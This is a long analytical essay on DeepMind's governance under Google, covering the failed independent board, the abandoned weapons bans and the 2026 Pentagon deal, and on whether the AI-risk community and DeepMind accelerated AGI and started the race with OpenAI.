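From 2016 the founders negotiated with Google for a new structure. According to Mallaby, the plan was for a board with three members for DeepMind, three for Google and three independent outsiders. Its main purpose was to decide what happened to AGI. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis wanted to make sure a future AGI would not be "chained to Google's profit incentives".

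A majority on the nine-member board would have been five votes, so if each bloc voted together, neither Google nor DeepMind could win alone, and the outsiders would decide any dispute between them. The 2014 agreement had relied on a panel whose known members were DeepMind's own founders, so the new board would have been a better check on DeepMind as well as on Google. But a lot would have depended on who could appoint and dismiss the outsiders. Google would also have kept paying for the researchers and computers, and the board could have done little if the AGI project ran out of money.

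The plan changed during the talks. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. The nonprofit-style structure would have weakened the link between control and ownership, since a nonprofit has no shareholders expecting a profit. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's managers felt that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working on.

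Google had little reason to agree. It had invested billions of dollars in AI, and Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, considered the technology the key to the company's future. DeepMind was far from covering its own costs. In 2017 it billed other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, £54 million and spent about £200 million on staff alone. The founders were asking Google to keep covering DeepMind's losses while giving up control of it.

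In 2013 Hassabis could bargain because other buyers wanted his company. After the sale, his power came mainly from his researchers' loyalty. Hodson pointed out that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's triumphs were also good publicity for Google. But Hassabis would have needed another backer with enormous computing power to walk out, and the founders would have risked losing the money they were still owed from the sale. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the date they could collect it by two years.

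The founders also lost allies. Page had been sympathetic to DeepMind, but he stepped down at the end of 2019 and Pichai took over Alphabet as well as Google. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book describes significant tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. Suleyman, who had cared most about the ethics board, left DeepMind for a job at Google around the time Page stepped down.

Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. According to Singh, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google would therefore be reviewing work it owned, which was almost the opposite of what the founders had asked for.

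### Trust instead of a board

This changed Hassabis's approach to safety. He told Mallaby, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had first wanted to guarantee safety in a "trustless" way, one that would work even if the people involved were unreliable. He later decided to put his energy into "creating real trust". He thought that a seat at the table would let him help decide safety questions when they came up, and that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis.

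He has a point about boards. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. That power was not much use once most of the staff threatened to leave, because the company could not do without them, and the board took him back within five days.

In his longer essay, Turner replies that an executive who takes part in the company's decisions faces the same pressures as a board member, usually more strongly. An executive owns shares, has friends among the other managers and may find it painful to admit that the company is doing wrong. What the executive says also stays private. Turner also notes that Hassabis lost faith in boards only after Pichai had refused him one. This suggests that relying on trust was Hassabis's second choice, though it does not make his argument wrong.

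### The end of the weapons ban

Google and DeepMind made two further promises about weapons in 2018. Thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out both weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract.

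The other promise was a pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, to neither take part in nor support "the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. DeepMind signed as an organisation. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman also signed, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

The 2014 bar became harder to apply in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The new unit, Google DeepMind, built the Gemini models that Google now sells. With hundreds of people from both laboratories working on the same models, almost everything Google offered its customers contained technology "coming out of DeepMind". The bar therefore either covered most of Google's AI or had little meaning left. Perrigo reports that Google has sold services including DeepMind's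 AI to the American and Israeli armed forces.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new Google AI principles without the earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he argued that the world had changed, with democratic values under threat and many companies now offering models once available to only a few. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He told Perrigo that Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

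The argument about availability is weaker than it looks, because armies that can get good models from many suppliers have less need of Google, even though a refusal by Google would then do less to keep AI out of war. Hassabis's examples of useful work for governments were cyber defence and biosecurity, both of which the 2018 principles had allowed.

Turner objects that weighing benefits against harms is not a principle. The point of ruling something out in advance is to stop anyone from arguing for it later, when there is money or political pressure to do it. This seems right. Hassabis may sincerely have kept the same values, but Google had replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a judgement that only its managers could make.

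### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other businesses, and Anthropic went to court.

Turner tried for several months to stop Google from accepting the same terms. He worried that "lawful" uses would include the mass analysis of personal data, because the surveillance laws weren't written with AI in mind. He thought Google could ignore a hundred unhappy engineers but might listen to one person it couldn't replace, so he turned to Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight. Dean publicly signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic.

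Turner also wrote a 25-page plan for a review body to advise on such contracts. The body would have had seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business, and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the AI staff would have learned of this from a yearly report. Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy people evaluate it, but they never gave him an assessment.

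News of Google's deal came out on 27 April, after more than 600 employees had signed a letter against it. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner said that Google had accepted that it could not veto particular uses. The contract includes wording about what the AI "should not" be used for, but Turner says this is not binding. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements on 1 May.

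Turner left on 9 June. Business Today (2026) reported that month that René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Google's Android system, had also resigned over the deal. The research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report of several more departures. Liguori's reasons had little to do with the fears that had led DeepMind to ask for safety terms in 2014. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to what armies were already doing with AI and was not worried about machines turning against humanity.

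### Who could have enforced the promises

| Promise | Who could enforce it | What enforcing it would have cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on military use (2014) | DeepMind's leaders, by suing or leaving | Their jobs, Google's computers and perhaps money from the sale |
| Ethics Board (2014) | Its members, once DeepMind had built AGI | A fight with the company that paid for the research |
| Google's AI principles (2018) | Google's own management | Military contracts and good relations with the government |
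| Pledge on autonomous weapons (2018) | Each person who signed it | A senior job |

The 2014 contract was hard for DeepMind to enforce because Google, the other party, was about to own it completely. A parent company can normally decide whether its subsidiary goes to court, so DeepMind could hardly sue Google without Google's permission. There is no sign that the contract gave any outsider the right to enforce it. Tallinn and the other investors sold their shares in the same deal, so those who worried about AI gave up their votes just as the promises took effect.

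The remaining option was to threaten to resign. The threat would have been most powerful coming from Hassabis or Dean, but there is no public evidence that either made it. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the Pentagon deal. He may be overestimating Dean's influence, given that Google had seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, but he has not publicly connected his departure with the deal, and Google is investing in his company.

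### What the promises achieved

As late as 2019, Hodson reported that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind. For about five years DeepMind had Google's money, chose its own research and built up a safety team. The terms of the sale probably helped, though Page's sympathy and DeepMind's fame may have mattered as much.

It is harder to say whether the bar on military use prevented anything. There is no well-known case of an army using DeepMind's technology in the first years after the sale. But DeepMind was then best known for programs that played games, so Google lost very little by accepting the bar. Google dropped its restrictions once the technology had become valuable to armies, when the restrictions would have mattered most.

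Google's 2018 promises had a clearer effect. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. Turner also acknowledges that Google withdrew from bidding on a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Employees deserve most of the credit for the 2018 principles, which had little to do with the sale of DeepMind.

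The promises also gave people something to hold Google to. Perrigo could ask Hassabis about a specific contract, and Turner could quote a pledge back to the people who had signed it. This embarrassed Google but did not stop it. The promises may also have persuaded idealistic researchers to join a company they would otherwise have avoided.

### Pressure from outside Google

In July 2026 Hassabis returned to the idea of a board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees Wall Street under a government regulator. Independent members would hold a majority of seats, compared with a third under the plan for DeepMind. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown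 to work, models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

This would be much harder for Google to cancel than a private agreement. Critics quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* noted that the proposal seemed to cover only models a company planned to release, and that a company might keep its most dangerous model for its own use.

The following month Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit and reports to Pichai. Hassabis still has a senior position, but he no longer runs the organisation that gave him his influence. He said he wanted time to focus on the big picture.

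Some DeepMind staff are trying to gain power through unions. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support at DeepMind for a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had acted in good faith throughout. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expects a vote soon among about 1,200 London employees and reports that the organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with them. But under British law, an employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays with a union recognised this way, so Google could still decline to discuss its military contracts.

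## Whether DeepMind would have existed without the community

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, and had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI. He also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

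Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning that AGI might kill everyone, so the compliment could easily be read as an insult. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted Bloomberg newsletter, Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't show whether he thought the claim was true.

Altman is a more reliable source on OpenAI than on DeepMind. In 2010 he was running Loopt, a location-sharing start-up, and he had no known part in DeepMind's funding. He probably hadn't heard the story from Yudkowsky either, since Yudkowsky had written two months before the post that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Altman also stood to gain by making the best-known opponent of AGI look like one of its founders.

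But someone inside the community had come to a similar conclusion eight days earlier. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told colleagues that the community and its offshoots had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought AGI would arrive at a very different time without that role, though he was quite uncertain. The message appears in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). Habryka had worked for the community for almost a decade and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm it had done. But he was disillusioned at the time. He was closing an office he had opened for its members, and a fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent donor, had badly shaken his trust in the people around him.

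### The argument in five premises

Altman and Habryka both left most of their reasoning unstated. In full, the acceleration argument goes something like this:

1. The community gave DeepMind's founders ideas, an introduction to Peter Thiel, and money.
2. Without this help, DeepMind would have started later, stayed smaller or not existed at all.
3. DeepMind sped up progress towards AGI.
4. DeepMind set off a race to build AGI.
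5. The extra speed and the race made a good outcome less likely.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises has to agree that the community brought AGI nearer. They could still consider this harmless, or even good, so the argument is an accusation only if the last premise is included. The first three are mostly historical claims, and there is evidence about each.

### What the community gave the founders

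The evidence that the community gave DeepMind its ideas is weak. Shane Legg credited Ray Kurzweil with convincing him that AGI was coming, and Demis Hassabis had decided to pursue AGI by 2005. Yudkowsky may have contributed to Altman's interest in AGI, but Legg and Hassabis did not need his influence to become interested. The community may have influenced how they thought about safety, but that would not have helped them build AGI sooner.

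Habryka observed that people worried about AGI had made a large share of the progress towards it, which suggested that the worry had led them to work on it. But he noted that the community might instead attract clever people who are open to weird ideas and who might have done the same work anyway. Legg seems to be an example, since he was working on the mathematics of general intelligence in the mid-1990s, before the Singularity Institute existed.

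The community's money is also weaker evidence than it seems that DeepMind needed the community. Thiel supplied most of the first round, but through a venture capital fund that expected a profit. Jaan Tallinn shared the community's fears but bought only about 1 percent of the company.

The best case for the community's importance is that it brought the founders and Thiel together, through the 2010 Singularity Summit and probably an introduction by Yudkowsky. According to Millicosm, Hassabis and Legg had gone to America to find seed capital. If so, they were using the conference because people who believed in AGI might meet people with money there. Very few other events could have offered that in 2010.

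### Whether the founders would have found money elsewhere

People who say DeepMind depended on the community often don't specify whether they are imagining history without a single introduction or without the whole community. The likely effects are quite different.

| What is missing | What would probably have changed |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's introduction | Very little. Hassabis was speaking at the Summit, had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and could have walked up to him at the party. |
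| The Singularity Summit | Hassabis would have needed another way to reach Thiel, such as a mutual acquaintance. |
| The Singularity Institute and everything around it | Thiel might have known less about AGI and been less willing to pay for it. Tallinn might never have become interested. |

The introduction alone seems unlikely to have been decisive. It gave Hassabis a minute or so of Thiel's attention, and he still had to earn the meeting where he made his pitch. The argument is more plausible if it is about the Summit or the community as a whole, because then it depends on how many other people would have funded an AGI company in 2010.

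In 2010, Ben Goertzel was trying to raise money for his OpenCog project. That October he published a budget for making fairly fast progress. It covered 33 people, most of them experienced programmers, and came to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought a team that relied less on Americans might do it for $10 million. He hoped the project would produce an "AGI toddler", a system that could learn and respond roughly like a small child in a robot body or a virtual world.

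Goertzel had discussed the project with a number of people who could afford to fund it. Many respected it but weren't confident enough that it would succeed. If they consulted an AI expert at their local university, he wrote, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. If they read Kurzweil instead, they would find a date of 2029 and might decide to start thinking about it in 2025. He concluded that AGI needed a demonstration as striking as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but he couldn't see how to produce one without serious funding.

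This supports the view that Thiel's money was hard to replace. But Goertzel, a former research director of the Singularity Institute, had far better connections to the community than Hassabis did. If those connections had been enough to get an AGI project funded, Goertzel should have been funded before Hassabis.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Goertzel. DeepMind raised $3.2 million in its first round. He was asking for about eight times that, and $3.2 million would have paid for less than eight months of his American plan. He also wanted the money for a particular design that he had been refining since about 1996, and his earlier company, Webmind, had failed. Hassabis's plan had the advantage of not depending on one design being right. Still, Goertzel's experience suggests that an introduction was useful only to someone who could make a rich person believe in the project.

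It also suggests that without Thiel, a poorer DeepMind might have survived much as OpenCog did. OpenCog carried on without $25 million. Goertzel expected to have enough to pay a handful of people for the next two years, and the project continued at that scale, though it never became a leading force in AI.

At least one other person at Thiel's firm wanted to invest. According to Shortform (2026), which summarises Mallaby's interview with Ferriss, Luke Nosek championed the DeepMind investment when most people saw AI as a dead end, and Thiel encouraged such bets by giving his partners a lot of freedom. Perhaps Nosek would have backed Hassabis even if Thiel and Hassabis had never met. But it is unclear how Nosek first heard of the company, and if he heard of it from Thiel, his support still depended on that meeting.

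The founders had several other options:

- They could have stayed at University College London and worked on AGI with research grants. This would have been much slower, because academic groups rarely employ dozens of engineers.
- Hassabis could have paid for research by making games, as he later considered doing. He knew the business, but designing games would have taken time away from AGI.
- They could have looked for other investors. Several did buy shares later, but Elon Musk met Hassabis through Thiel, and Tallinn owed his interest to Yudkowsky. Neither would necessarily have been available in a world without the community. Horizons Ventures, which had no obvious link to it, is a better example.
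- They could have waited until neural networks became fashionable.

The last option limits how long a delay could plausibly have been. AlexNet set off a competition for neural network researchers, and Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company in March 2013, two and a half years after the founders registered DeepMind. Hassabis and Legg would surely have found a backer by then, though perhaps only as employees. They would also have had to pay researchers much more, and they would have lacked the team they actually assembled in those years.

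OpenAI's founding in 2015 is poor evidence that somebody would have founded an AGI laboratory by then in any case, because OpenAI was partly a response to DeepMind. According to Stellar Moments, Altman has said that Hassabis and his team started working on AI "before anyone else in the modern era" and inspired OpenAI. Building AGI was still an unusual ambition in 2015. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman said he could not overstate how "heretical" it had been to announce that goal.

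Some version of DeepMind would probably have existed without the community. Hassabis had been working towards it for five years, had already run one company, and had found a partner who expected AGI in the 2020s. But the company would quite likely have been smaller at first, and it might have started two or three years later. The chance that it would never have existed is lower but not negligible, since founders often give up on companies.

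### DeepMind's effect on the pace of research

DeepMind's first famous result, in December 2013, was a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network took the last few frames and estimated how many points each possible joystick move would eventually bring. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate and occasionally tried a random one. It stored its past moves and their results, and repeatedly trained on them, correcting each estimate to match the points it had received plus its highest estimate for the next position.

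The researchers used the same network design and settings for every game. Their system beat earlier programs on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Computer scientists had been using rewards to teach programs to play games for decades, and a program at IBM had played backgammon very well in the early 1990s. DeepMind showed that the approach could work directly from images, without anyone telling the program what the objects on the screen were. Many other groups then adopted the approach.

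AlphaGo was a bigger surprise. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists expected the best humans to stay ahead for another decade. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to judge who was winning, and it searched only the lines of play that looked worthwhile. It learned from games between strong human players and then from playing against itself. Its victory over Lee Sedol convinced many people outside the field that AI was advancing faster than they had thought.

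Other groups were also working on Go. Facebook had a program called Darkforest, which also used neural networks and had reached the level of a strong amateur by the start of 2016. It was well behind AlphaGo, but work like this suggests that a machine would have beaten the best human players without DeepMind, probably a few years later.

The advances that led most directly to today's AI came from elsewhere:

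- AlexNet won its 2012 contest, called ImageNet, by an enormous margin. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Hinton's group trained it on two ordinary graphics cards.
- Google Brain, which Google had started in 2011, showed in 2012 that a very large network could learn to detect cats by looking at images from YouTube, although nobody had labelled them.
- In 2017 researchers at Google, several of them from Google Brain, introduced the transformer, the type of neural network that almost all large language models now use.
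- From 2018 OpenAI trained a series of larger and larger transformers to predict text, which led to ChatGPT.

The boom in neural networks would have happened without DeepMind. DeepMind had no part in AlexNet, and Google started Google Brain before it bought DeepMind. Facebook was also building a large AI group before that purchase, and hired the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun to run it in December 2013.

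According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws in about 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. Scaling laws are regular patterns that let researchers predict how much a language model will improve with more computing power, more data and a larger size. The review quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Since DeepMind misjudged the decisive method, it can't have done much to speed up that method's development in those years.

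Later, DeepMind did contribute to language models. In 2022 its researchers showed that developers had been building models too big for the amount of text used to train them. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable parameters, did better than an earlier one with 280 billion that had taken about as much computing power to train, because Chinchilla had learned from over four times as much text. Other companies changed their training methods in response. DeepMind researchers had also worked with OpenAI on learning from human preferences.

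The Atari and Go work may turn out to be more important than it seemed in 2020. Companies now train language models by reward to solve problems in mathematics and programming, which is more like how AlphaGo was trained than like learning to predict text. But PPO, the algorithm that did most to bring this kind of training to language models, came from OpenAI. DeepMind probably deserves some of the credit because it made training by reward exciting and showed how much it could achieve, though it is hard to say how much credit.

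Judging DeepMind's effect on the field also requires comparing what its researchers did together with what they would have done separately. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the Atari work, had been Hinton's student, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had been LeCun's. Both would probably have stayed in the field without DeepMind. Many of the company's other researchers would have gone to Google, Facebook or a university, and would have made some of the same discoveries there.

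There are reasons to think this difference was substantial. For several years DeepMind's researchers had a lot of money, a shared aim and little pressure to make products. Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI had recruited so well because the goal of building AGI put off 99 percent of people and left the most original ones. He has an obvious reason to flatter his early staff, but the argument is plausible, and DeepMind had been recruiting people to work on the same goal five years earlier.

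DeepMind clearly sped up the use of neural networks in reinforcement learning, perhaps by a couple of years. It probably did much less to speed up language models, which have been the main route to more general AI since about 2020. So the third premise is true, but the effect may be rather small. This estimate leaves out any speedup DeepMind caused by prompting other companies to compete with it.

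### An illustrative calculation

The premises can be combined in a rough formula:

speed-up = p × d × f

- **p** is the chance that the founders would have failed without the introduction.
- **d** is how much later a comparable laboratory would have appeared if they had failed.
- **f** is the fraction of that delay that would have passed on to the field as a whole.

The numbers below are invented to show how the argument works. They aren't estimates that anyone has defended.

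| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure (p) | 30% | 80% |
| Delay (d) | 2 years | 4 years |
| Fraction passed on (f) | One quarter | One half |
| Speed-up | About 2 months | 1.6 years |

In the low case, 0.3 × 24 months × 0.25 comes to 1.8 months. The high case is more than ten times as large, although each of its three numbers is less than three times its counterpart in the low case. This is why people who agree on most of the history can disagree so much about how much the community accelerated AGI.

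Raising only the chance of failure in the low case to 80 percent increases the speed-up to 4.8 months, while doubling either of the other two numbers increases it to only 3.6 months. The chance of failure therefore matters most within these ranges. But 80 percent is hard to believe if only the introduction had been missing, because Hassabis was already going to the party and had other ways to continue if Thiel said no. Even 30 percent may be a little high. A high chance of failure would be more reasonable if the whole community had been missing.

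But the fraction passed on to the field is the most uncertain number in reality, because it could easily lie outside the range in the table. If it were 5 percent instead of 25, the speed-up in the low case would shrink to about 11 days. The importance of AlexNet and the transformer suggests a low value, as does the likelihood that DeepMind's staff would have done similar work elsewhere. A higher value would be right if future systems depend heavily on methods that DeepMind pioneered.

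Cheaper computing is another reason to choose a low value. A laboratory that started two years late would have had faster chips and could have read what others had published in the meantime, so it could have repeated much of the early work more quickly. A late start would have delayed AGI by the full two years only if progress depended on a long chain of discoveries, each impossible without the one before. Some progress did, but researchers have also found several different network designs that perform about equally well once they have enough computing power.

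The formula leaves out some things that could matter. In the low case, DeepMind has a 70 percent chance of starting on time, which the formula counts as no loss. But without Thiel's money, the company might have been smaller. If that had set it back by six months, with a quarter of the delay passed on as before, the loss would grow by 0.7 × 6 × 0.25, or about one month, to nearly three months.

The formula also leaves out anything the community did to slow AGI down. Yudkowsky had put off his own plans to build AGI until he knew how to make it safe. When Goertzel published his budget in 2010, an anonymous reader replied that they were glad he lacked the money, because nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI. Attitudes like this may have discouraged a few donors and programmers. The effect was probably small, since none of the projects they might have supported looked close to success.

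Some members of the community have suggested much larger figures. In the discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one commenter was "very angry" and put the speed-up at around five years. Another gave only about a 3 percent chance that people close to the community had sped things up by more than a decade. Both were talking about everything the community had done, including its influence on OpenAI and Anthropic. A five-year estimate has to rest mainly on the companies that came after DeepMind. To get five years from the founding of DeepMind alone, one would have to assume that the founders were certain to fail without the community, that nobody would start a comparable laboratory for ten years, and that half the delay passed on to the field. The replacement would then have appeared in 2020, eight years after AlexNet.

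## Whether DeepMind started the race, and whether that made things worse

In his June 2011 interview, Shane Legg said that too few people knew about the risks from AI, but that greater awareness could be "a double edged sword". He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start "some kind of arms race", which he expected to be bad.

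In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, largely because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. This was close to the secret panic Legg had described, except that they announced it publicly. OpenAI's founding is also the main evidence for the acceleration argument's fourth premise, that DeepMind set off a race to build AGI. The fifth and last premise is that the race and any extra speed made a good outcome less likely.

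### How OpenAI began

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the lawsuit has made much of the founders' correspondence public.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

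Coming first was part of the plan from the beginning. In June Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". He wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology.

Altman's first email named Google, not DeepMind, but DeepMind soon came up constantly. On 11 December, hours before the public announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The next day, OpenAI raised the salary of each founding team member by $100,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably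 pass 10 percent within two or three years.

Musk was presumably describing Hassabis's hope for a singleton. To someone who didn't trust Hassabis, that hope sounded like a plan for a dictatorship and a good reason to start a rival.

More about Musk's view of Hassabis came out around the 2026 trial. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, called Musk "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis, according to an article from The Verge reposted by Digitpatrox. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" In a 2016 email, Musk complained that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI was in the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play with toys.

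PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a February 2018 message to Musk from his associate Shivon Zilis. She saw "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted he could do much about it. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero unless it changed dramatically.

The emails are good evidence, because the founders wrote most of them years before anyone sued. They leave little doubt that fear of Google and DeepMind was a major reason for starting OpenAI. It is harder to say whether Google without DeepMind would have frightened the founders enough to start it. Google Brain had far more computing power than DeepMind. In July 2017, when OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to help found OpenAI, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and that DeepMind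 had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo.

Still, DeepMind was the part of Google that openly intended to build AGI, and Hassabis was the person Musk kept worrying about. Without DeepMind and Hassabis, Musk and Altman might well have founded something like OpenAI a few years later than they did.

The early AI risk community may also have contributed to the race by persuading OpenAI's founders that AGI was worth fearing. Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and in a 2023 tweet Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The community told people that AGI might be powerful enough to end the world, and some of them concluded that they should build it before somebody worse did. This is closer to what Legg had warned about, and it doesn't depend on the introductions made at Peter Thiel's party.

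### Quarrels and control

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation, testifying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). By his account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, when Musk said he was worried, accused him of favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

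The dates make it doubtful that Musk's quarrel with Page fully explains the founding of OpenAI. Metz and colleagues placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, about two months after Altman had suggested the project. Other accounts date it to 2013, which would mean that Musk waited two years to act on it. Musk also said in pre-trial testimony that Page stopped speaking to him only after Sutskever chose OpenAI over Google, so their friendship seems to have survived the quarrel.

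Musk's opponents in court gave a less flattering account of his motives. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children. Brockman said much the same. He also testified that Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit company to compete with DeepMind and beat Hassabis, whom he disliked, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026). Mallaby's biography of Hassabis reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius because he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

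Altman and Brockman were defendants and had good reason to make Musk look greedy, but the emails partly support their account. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he was afraid Hassabis would create one. It therefore made no sense, they argued, to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

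A jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's later conduct, so the verdict doesn't settle why its founders started the company.

Personal feelings explain much of Musk's intensity and may help explain how quickly the money appeared. They don't explain why Altman wrote the first email, since he had no known quarrel with Page or Hassabis at the time. Musk's quarrel with Page was itself about AI, and he would hardly have cared what Page thought of digital life-forms if he hadn't expected Google to build them.

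### Money, ChatGPT and China

Technology companies were already competing for AI researchers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year, and that Google was paying a second researcher $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in shares. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified before the trial that Microsoft had been following DeepMind because it wanted to take part in the breakthroughs that neural networks promised. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

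Companies would therefore have competed fiercely in AI even without DeepMind or OpenAI. But most of these companies wanted to improve products such as translation, and few of their leaders talked about AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI gave the competition the more ambitious goal of building AGI.

The race also made OpenAI more commercial. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete with Google. He added that if OpenAI kept publishing its research, Google could copy the work, and OpenAI might be "making things worse". He suggested a for-profit company or, preferably, attaching OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following year.

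OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains how intense the race has become. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

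In a conversation at Stanford published in June (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis said that the only scientific surprise of the previous 15 years had probably been how well transformers handled language. He had not expected a system to learn so much from the internet without acting in the world. The transformers' success with language turned AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and investment followed. *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Alphabet's capital spending at nearly $200 billion a year, most of it on AI.

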